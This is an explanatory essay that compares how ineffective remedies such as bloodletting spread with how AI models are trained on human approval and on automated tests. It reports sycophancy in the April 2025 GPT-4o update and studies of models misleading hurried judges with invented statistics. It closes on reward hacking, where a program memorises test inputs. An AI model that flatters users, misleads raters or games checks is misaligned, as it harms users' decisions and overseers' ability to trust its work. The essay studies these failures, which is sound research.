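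The result also depends on how people choose what to copy. Tanaka and colleagues assume that observers copy remedies in proportion to how often they see them, without judging whether they work. In the example with 2 and 10 days, the useless remedy loses its whole advantage if each sighting of the effective one is five times as likely to lead someone to adopt it. They defend the assumption by arguing that observers can seldom tell whether a neighbour has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. They also cite evidence that people copy baby names, pottery designs and dog breeds in this way. That evidence is weak support for a model of medicine, because baby names don't succeed or fail as remedies do. People can also ask each other what worked, and Tanaka and colleagues accept that this might sometimes cancel the effect.

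The useless remedy can also lose its advantage if patients abandon it. If nobody abandons the effective remedy, the useless one stays ahead in the example only if patients who are still ill would persist with it for more than 2.5 days on average. Social pressure to use traditional remedies would make them persist longer, as would having put effort into learning a difficult treatment.

The useless remedy does less well if people go on displaying a treatment after they recover. If they display it half as often once they are well, the effective remedy gets 51 displays over 100 days and the useless one gets 55. A slightly higher rate of abandonment would reverse the order. Recurring illness also favours remedies that work, because satisfied users keep them and display them again at the next attack.

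For the same reason, Tanaka and colleagues expect methods of getting and preparing food to be more reliable than medicines. Hunger returns every day, and nobody recovers from it without eating. This argument applies to food that fails to satisfy hunger, but not to slow poisoning from badly prepared cassava.

The model fits home remedies better than it fits bloodletting. In the ethnographic records that identify who did the bleeding, it was always someone other than the patient, so the spread of the practice depended on healers' beliefs as well as on what patients displayed. Tanaka and colleagues mention a similar case, the "firing" of lame horses, in which owners burn the animal's leg. Owners have done this for millennia, and many still do, although trials have found it ineffective. The owners decide whether to continue the treatment, while the horses suffer the harm.

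### Subjective selection

The anthropologist Manvir Singh has proposed a more general account, which he calls subjective selection. People want things such as a cure, rain or a quiet baby. They try out practices, keep the ones that seem to work, and alter or drop the rest. Over time, practices become better at satisfying the people who judge them, because those people's evaluation is the selection criterion.

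Singh's best-known example is shamanism. Illness, weather and luck in hunting matter greatly to people and are hard to control. A healer who enters a trance and no longer seems like an ordinary human can more believably claim to influence them. Clients prefer convincing healers, other healers copy their methods, and the performances become more convincing whether or not more patients recover.

Divination can pass the same test on very weak evidence. A diviner who guesses the sex of 100 unborn babies will be right about 50 times. Suppose 60% of the parents given a correct prediction tell their neighbours, but only 20% of the others do. The neighbours then hear about 30 successes and 10 failures, and will conclude that the diviner is right three times out of four. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) attributes the reputation of some medical treatments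 to this general kind of biased feedback. Healers may add to the bias. In *Building an explanatory model for snakebite envenoming care in the Brazilian Amazon*, indigenous caregivers stressed their successes in detailed stories. Some snakes bite without injecting venom, so even a healer whose treatment does nothing will have true stories of recovery.

People can still judge a practice well when its effects are quick and large. Someone who builds a canoe finds out the same day whether it floats, so subjective selection will favour canoes that float. The same holds for a medicine that stops diarrhoea within hours. If a remedy works within an hour for 90% of patients, when only 10% would otherwise have improved that fast, a family will notice after a few attempts. But if it raises the share of patients who recover within a week from 50% to 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires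 nearly 400 patients in each of two groups. No family sees that many cases, and few village healers could keep track of them.

There is some evidence that traditional knowledge as a whole does people good. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* reports that among the Tsimane', who hunt and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, people who share more of the group's knowledge are better nourished and have healthier children. This correlation may arise because healthier or more sociable people learn more. The measure also covered knowledge in general, so it can't show which remedies work. People who use traditional medicines may have doubts about them too. *Are we romanticizing traditional knowledge?* (2024) describes indigenous people who wanted visiting researchers to tell them whether their own medicines were effective.

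Bloodletting had quick, visible effects, but they did not show whether it helped the patient. Patients who lost enough blood became faint, and many doctors took this as a sign that the treatment was working. Perceived success is a good guide only when the effects people can see are the ones they want from the treatment. Likewise, people's approval of an AI model's answers is a good guide only when what they can see in the answers is what they want from them.

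### Pierre Louis counts his patients

Long experience did not correct the error. In *Bloodletting Then and Now* (1867), a Kentucky doctor named Spillman drew on 35 years of "observation and experience". He had noticed that some patients did as well without bleeding, and he bled patients less than his neighbours did, but he still considered it indispensable in many other cases. When he bled a patient who then recovered, he could not see what would have happened without the bleeding.

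The idea of a proper comparison was already old. *The 'bloody Moloch'* recounts that around 1643 the Flemish physician Joan Baptista van Helmont challenged his rivals to divide fever patients into two groups by lot and treat one with bleeding and purging and the other without. The James Lind Library, which collects material on the history of testing treatments, also has a commentary on a controlled trial of bloodletting that Alexander Lesassier Hamilton reported in 1816.

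The French physician Pierre Louis examined the records of 77 previously healthy patients with pneumonia and grouped them by when their bleeding began. It began in the first four days of the illness for 41 patients, of whom 18 died (44%), and between the fifth and ninth days for the other 36, of whom 9 died (25%). Among the survivors, those bled early recovered about three days sooner. Louis published his findings in 1828 and at greater length in 1835. He concluded that bleeding did much less for pneumonia than doctors believed, though he did not tell them to stop.

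Louis's figures do not prove that early bleeding killed people. With so few patients, a gap in deaths this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Doctors may also have bled the sickest-looking patients earliest. Patients had to survive until the fifth day to enter the late group, which makes late bleeding look safer than it was. Because doctors bled every patient, Louis could not compare bleeding with not bleeding.

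Counting nevertheless gave doctors better evidence than Spillman's 35 years of practice had given him. Louis included every patient in the series in his table, so a death that a doctor would rather forget counted as much as a memorable recovery. He also compared patients who had the same disease but were treated differently. If early bleeding saved lives as doctors believed, the group bled early should have had clearly fewer deaths, but it had more.

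Many doctors trusted tradition and their own experience over another man's numbers and were unwilling to give up bloodletting. In 1838 an anonymous reviewer of a German book, *On the Injurious Consequences of Unnecessary and Immoderate Bloodletting*, accused its author of exaggerating the dangers, even in cases where English doctors considered the fitness of bleeding "fully demonstrated".

Doctors did eventually stop, but perhaps for other reasons. For *The Open Body Closed*, Drakman (2024) read more than 8,000 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors and found that they gave up bloodletting silently, decades before bacteriology. She argues that they had stopped seeing the body as a system of flows that bleeding could set right and had come to see it as closed, so that bleeding was a loss of blood. If she is right, Swedish doctors dropped a harmful treatment mainly because it no longer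 made sense to them.

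## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on human approval

Developers rely heavily on people's ratings of chatbot answers, in a training method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though raters judge an answer before they can see its effects. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

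### From a comparison to a trained model

A rater reads a request and two answers to it, then chooses the better answer. The developer collects thousands of these choices and fits a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 choose a flattering answer over a frank one, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read.

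The reward model then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for answers very unlike the ones that raters compared. The training program tries to maximise

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ stands for the model's probabilities before this stage and $\pi$ for its probabilities afterwards. KL measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of moving away. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the optimum, which in this notation (their β is the inverse of this one) is

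$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

for an answer *y* to a request *x*, with *Z* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the share rule again, with exp(*r*/β) as an answer's fitness.

Suppose a model starts out flattering its users in 10% of its answers, flattering answers score 1 more than frank ones, and β is 0.25. The flattering answers get a weight of 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 and the frank ones a weight of 0.9, so flattery rises to 5.46 / 6.36, or about 86%. The result depends heavily on β:

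| β | Fitness of flattery relative to frankness | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

The raters were the same in every row, and 27% of them preferred the frank answer. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals the covariance between the behaviour and exp(*r*/β) across the starting model's answers, divided by the mean of exp(*r*/β). This is the covariance term in Price's equation. The starting model matters a good deal. The training that raised flattery from 10% of answers to 86% would raise it only to about 5% if the starting model flattered in 0.1% of answers.

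Training can make a model more flattering even if raters dislike flattery on average. In a hypothetical example, 10% of a model's answers are flattering before training, and every frank answer scores 0. Nine-tenths of the flattering answers are clumsy and score −0.5, and the rest are skilful and score 2, so flattery averages −0.25. At β = 2, training makes flattery slightly rarer. At β = 0.25, flattery rises to 97% of answers, nearly all of it skilful. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of change in this way.

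### What a rater has to go on

Raters compare two answers to a request using what they already know, perhaps in a few minutes. They can judge whether an answer is clear and addresses the question, and they can often tell whether it is true. But if somebody asks whether to stop taking a medicine or lend money to a brother, the results come later and usually affect someone other than the rater. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a collection of comparisons called HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, but they did not face the results of acting on it.

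A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button does have the problem they asked about. However, the button is under the answer, so users normally press it before acting on the advice. They could change their rating months later, but they would have little reason to. Raters see consequences before rating only in some experiments, and those consequences are simulated.

Comparing two answers also cannot reinforce or discourage qualities they share. Mattsson notes that when a judge chooses between two accurate answers to a mathematical question, the choice reinforces something other than accuracy, such as brevity or an authoritative voice. Likewise, if both answers contain a mistake that will take ten years to discover, the choice cannot discourage that mistake.

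### How the update went wrong

The details come from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

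A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores flattery 0.5 below frankness, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 1 above. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery scores 0.2 below frankness overall, and with β = 0.25 it falls from 10% of answers to about 5%. If they have 40%, flattery scores 0.1 above frankness and rises to about 14%. Training favors flattery once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. These figures are invented, and OpenAI gave no measurements. It called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings are a likely contributor to the sycophancy but not a proven cause.

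OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on the company's fixed sets of test questions, but none of those used in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", although their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the users' positive response.

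So OpenAI used users' approval twice, first as part of the reward and then as a reason to release the model. The A/B test could not be an independent check on a model trained to please users, because it also measured whether the model pleased them.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise says the model endorsed harmful ideas. On Sunday OpenAI responded to this behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

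### After the rollback

OpenAI promised in its first post to revise how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It promised in the second to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to take expert testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, but it did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

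Measuring long-term satisfaction gives some harms time to appear before people judge the advice. But people can still be satisfied for years with advice that is doing damage, as Henrich's imagined mother was with her quicker bread.

OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which risks making models agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles and users were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to user profiles, not how often real users encounter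 the problem.

Developers still train on comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues describe fitting a reward to them as standard. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit the raters' choices, so the criterion is the same. Without any profile, the 14 models in the test agreed inappropriately with between 0.2% and 48% of the messages. Current training evidently doesn't always produce sycophancy, but many models still show it.

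### Whether raters prefer agreement

A common explanation is that people like to hear that they are right and reward models accordingly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature shifted the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

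Sharma and colleagues then wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access generally preferred an answer that explained the error to one that convincingly endorsed it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 model, did worse. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, which made the endorsements unusually persuasive, so this was closer to a stress test than to ordinary training.

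The researchers found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and imitation also contributed to it. Some forms of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when the researchers used the reward model only to choose the best of up to 32 answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since looked at three collections of human choices. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and Community Alignment, which gathers the views of raters in five countries.

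| Source of the choices | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers is weak, and much of it appears where agreement is right, such as when the user has stated a fact correctly. When the user made an unjustified moral claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. Who the raters are and what they think their job is evidently affect which answers they reward.

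A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. If we leave out the ties in HH-RLHF and assume that the reward model attributes the remaining difference to agreeableness alone, the gap in reward is ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. With β = 0.25, the share of agreeable answers would then rise from 10% to 31%. With the Community Alignment figures, it would rise only to 14%. Some of this extra agreement would be justified, but a model trained mostly on users who were right could learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

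### Convincing answers and correct ones

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then had people judge answers the models gave before and after this training. The judges had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

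After training, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 47% to 70% on one set of story questions and from 30% to 48% on the programs. The trained model backed up wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations that people found more convincing than before. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the simple tests that judges wrote.

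However, the experiment on stories had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score only how persuasive an argument sounded, and the model being trained had little to learn except persuasion.

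Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with a newer language model, gave both models the full text and allowed step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment found no gain. When they kept the newer model but took the stories away again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut short about a third of the problems.

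In the rerun, approval was a good guide when the judge could see the evidence. Wen and colleagues had shown, perhaps unintentionally, that it can be a poor guide when the judge can't. This matters for advice because a reward model can be given the rest of a story but not what later happens in a user's life.

### What sycophantic answers do to users

Experiments suggest that people like answers that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers weakened participants' intentions to act for the good of others, but participants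 rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

For this kind of advice, the correlation *r* between approval and outcome was negative, at least when comparing sycophantic answers with others. The outcome here was what people said they intended to do, which is much closer to a consequence than a rating is, but it doesn't show how their conflicts ended.

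Agreement can also distort what users believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of sampling. Suppose an adviser agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 30% of the time when you are wrong. If you were 50% sure of something, the adviser's agreement should make you 75% sure, and independent agreement from three such advisers should make you 96% sure. An adviser who agrees 90% of the time in either case gives you no information. Users who mistake this adviser for the first may become 96% sure of an opinion after three agreements, even though it is no more likely to be right than before.

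The same review describes earlier work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Users who see a model this way would have no reason to complain about it. If developers train the next model on these users' ratings, the training will further reward agreement with them.

### AI graders and written rubrics

Developers increasingly use a language model to rate answers. The model receives a request, an answer and usually a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain), and returns a score. It can rate far more answers than people could at the same cost. Developers were already doing this with Claude 2, whose reward model learned about helpfulness from human judgements and about harmlessness from AI judgements, according to Sharma and colleagues.

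Whether this changes the selection criterion depends on how the grader scores answers. A grader that imitates human raters applies the same criterion and is likely to copy their weaknesses. A rubric can change the criterion. If it requires answers to correct the user's mistakes, the grader will give credit for a correction that would have annoyed the user. A rubric can also include what people learned from earlier outcomes, as when physicians write one for medical answers. But the grader still scores the answer before anybody has followed it, and it gets no information about what happens afterward.

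A rubric can favour sycophancy without anyone intending it to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked a model to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid awkward corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

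The team trained one small model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite values. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and the model trained on the attractive value agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values. Training had amplified a bias in the text of the rubrics. But the effect is small, and the team had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

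Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the example with a 10% flatterer, the penalty would be 1, which exactly cancels the advantage of flattery. A penalty on all agreement would also punish a model for agreeing with users who are right, so someone still has to judge whether the user is right before applying it.

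### How good approval can be

Most of these failures involve raters who were hurried or lacked the means to check, but the method doesn't require either condition. A developer can hire experts, pay them to take their time and let them consult sources. For their story questions, Wen and colleagues assessed hurried raters against "correct" answers that were themselves the verdicts of three to five people working without a time limit.

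The GPT-4o case supports this too. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, but the users in the A/B test were content, and the company mistakenly sided with the users. If it had relied on the experts' approval instead, it might not have released the update.

Raters can also recognise much harm before it happens. A rater who knows that unsoaked bitter cassava can be poisonous will reject a recipe that leaves out the soaking. People learned this by getting sick, and a rater can apply the knowledge in a minute. In such cases, approval brings lessons from earlier outcomes into training.

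Raters can't teach a model something that nobody has learned yet. In 1820, a panel of eminent physicians with every medical textbook and as much time as they wanted would have marked down an answer that advised against bleeding a patient with pneumonia.

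## DeepSeek-R1 and training on answers that can be checked

Developers don't need raters when a program can check a model's answers, for example by comparing a sum with its known result or running tests on software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and treats it as an improvement on human feedback because nobody has to rate anything. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* adds that readers' preferences are subjective, whereas answers to mathematics and programming problems can be verified.

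DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described its training in *DeepSeek-R1*, released as a preprint in January and published in *Nature* in September.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by training a pretrained model without showing it any example answers. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, giving its reasoning and then a final result. For mathematics problems, it had to put the result in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the system ran the model's code on a set of test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The model also received a separate reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

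The program then compared each answer with the others to the same problem, a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the first answer more probable and the other three less so.

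In a group of 16, the advantages depend on how many answers are correct:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

A right answer is reinforced strongly when few others in its group are right. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. In the terms of Price's equation, the covariance between correctness and advantage equals the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.43 in the group of four, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers are right, and is zero when all the answers get the same reward.

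So the model needs some ability to begin with, because selection can't introduce new actions. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer. Guo and colleagues credit their starting model's plausible attempts to the mathematics and code it had been trained on.

Two things limit the updates. The program caps the gain in one update from making a good answer more probable, and it applies the penalty from the previous section for moving away from a reference copy. The penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the program replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. These settings let a model move very far from where it started, which is safe only if the check is hard to fool.

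### What the training achieved

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, because the model increasingly went back over its own work. Nobody had written examples of this for it to imitate, and its answers were checked only for their result and format. Rechecking presumably spread because answers that included it were right more often. This is the closest thing in language model training to a causally opaque custom.

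To reduce the chance that the model had memorised the test questions, DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions before 2023 and removed passages that overlapped with the test, though Guo and colleagues admit that paraphrases could have slipped through. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence against memorisation, because the olympiad postdates the text used to train the starting model.

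Newer models score far higher in both mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the post also gives reasons to doubt what that figure means.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, and its reward did nothing to discourage either fault. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In a separate trial on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered performance on programming. DeepSeek then had the model write many answers, kept about 600,000 good ones, and trained on these along with 200,000 examples of other kinds, such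 as writing and translation. The last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Because R1's training mixed these methods, only R1-Zero shows the effect of the checks alone.

### What a right answer establishes

In mathematics, a correct proof is the outcome people want, so the correlation *r* between the criterion and the outcome is 1. A sound proof shows that a theorem is true without further evidence, and it doesn't matter that the checker has no stake in the result.

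Guo and colleagues left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. They instead rewarded responses whose final answer matched the known one. A flawed argument therefore receives the full reward if it ends in the right number.

The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek used 22,000 of them on scientific subjects, with four to eight options each, so a model that guesses blindly will get 12.5% to 25% right. With four options, four blind guesses will quite often produce the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, and the program will reinforce whatever reasoning came with the lucky guess. The effects of such luck average out over many groups, but training will keep reinforcing a bad habit if it finds the right option more often than chance. One such habit is assuming that a pattern in the first few cases continues forever, which works well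 on exam questions because examiners like tidy answers.

In mathematics, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language remove most of this difficulty. The only remaining question is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Software is different because passing tests is only a proxy for what people want from a program. They want it to work for years, handle inputs nobody has thought of yet, keep attackers out, and be written so that the next programmer can understand and change it. Tests cover only a finite list of inputs on the day they run. There is now some evidence on how well passing them predicts these other qualities.

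### Good fixes that fail and incomplete ones that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. A program then runs tests on the model's solution. Some tests should fail before the fix and pass after it, while others should pass both times, to check that nothing else has broken. Developers long used this benchmark to measure progress. It isn't a training set, but DeepSeek's training included 8,000 bug-fixing problems with the same design, so faults in the benchmark's tests suggest that the training rewards may have had similar faults.

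OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the problems accepted only one way of writing the solution, and the tests for 18.8% checked for features that the description never mentioned.

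One of these problems concerns a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer wrote but the problem description doesn't mention. A correct solution fails if it gives the function another name.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems, which were hard for a model. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

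An overly strict test can do harm as a reward even if it lets no bad code through, because it also penalizes correct code. Suppose a model writes four correct solutions to the diagram problem and only one uses the name get_annotation. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and training makes the other three solutions less probable. If the model used the right name because it had seen the original repair during pretraining, training has rewarded memorization. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added the parameter the hidden tests required.

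OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited the new benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of those broken (27.4% of the whole set). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

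Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers gave this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents in only 4.1%. The reviewers disagreed most about this fault, which also matters most for training because loose tests reward bad code.

A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. They may have guessed unstated requirements, seen some of the solutions, or benefited from loose tests. In any of these cases, the last ten points are weak evidence of how good the models are at programming.

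### What the people who look after the code think

The audits show that tests can be wrong by their own standard. Code that passes sound tests may still not be code that anybody would want. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change (called a pull request, or PR). As *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) explains, they consider whether the change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it works.

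METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these decisions with test results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 by people, without being told which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore scored the models against that baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests (35 points without it), and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed.

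Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards. More seriously, some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported fault even though they had passed the tests meant to check that.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of doing better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. The size of the gap has probably changed since then. The existence of a gap is less surprising, because models get no credit from tests for writing code that is easy to read.

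A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a crowdworker's, since maintainers have to live with the code they let in. But it is still a prediction, made before the code has been used in the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews earlier research on how maintainers make these decisions. A study of 659,501 pull requests from 2014 found that an author's previous dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers improved the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A more recent study followed 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that being merged was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. Another found that projects merged most changes written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but nearly half of them only after a person had revised them.

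There are at least two gaps between a passed test and the outcome. Maintainers would reject much of the code that passes, and their acceptance is itself a weak guide to how the code turns out. To measure *r* properly, somebody would have to follow code for years and record the failures, security breaches and hours spent on repairs. But a model can learn from millions of attempts only if each reward arrives within minutes or hours. Guo and colleagues report that even running the tests of real software projects took long enough to limit how much of that training they did.

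### Earning the reward without doing the work

A test with a gap in it does more harm in training than in an audit, because training samples many answers and reinforces any that exploit the gap. Suppose a programming task has five known test inputs. A model can write a program that works, or one that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both get a reward of 1. If a group contains one of each and two failures, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces both programs equally.

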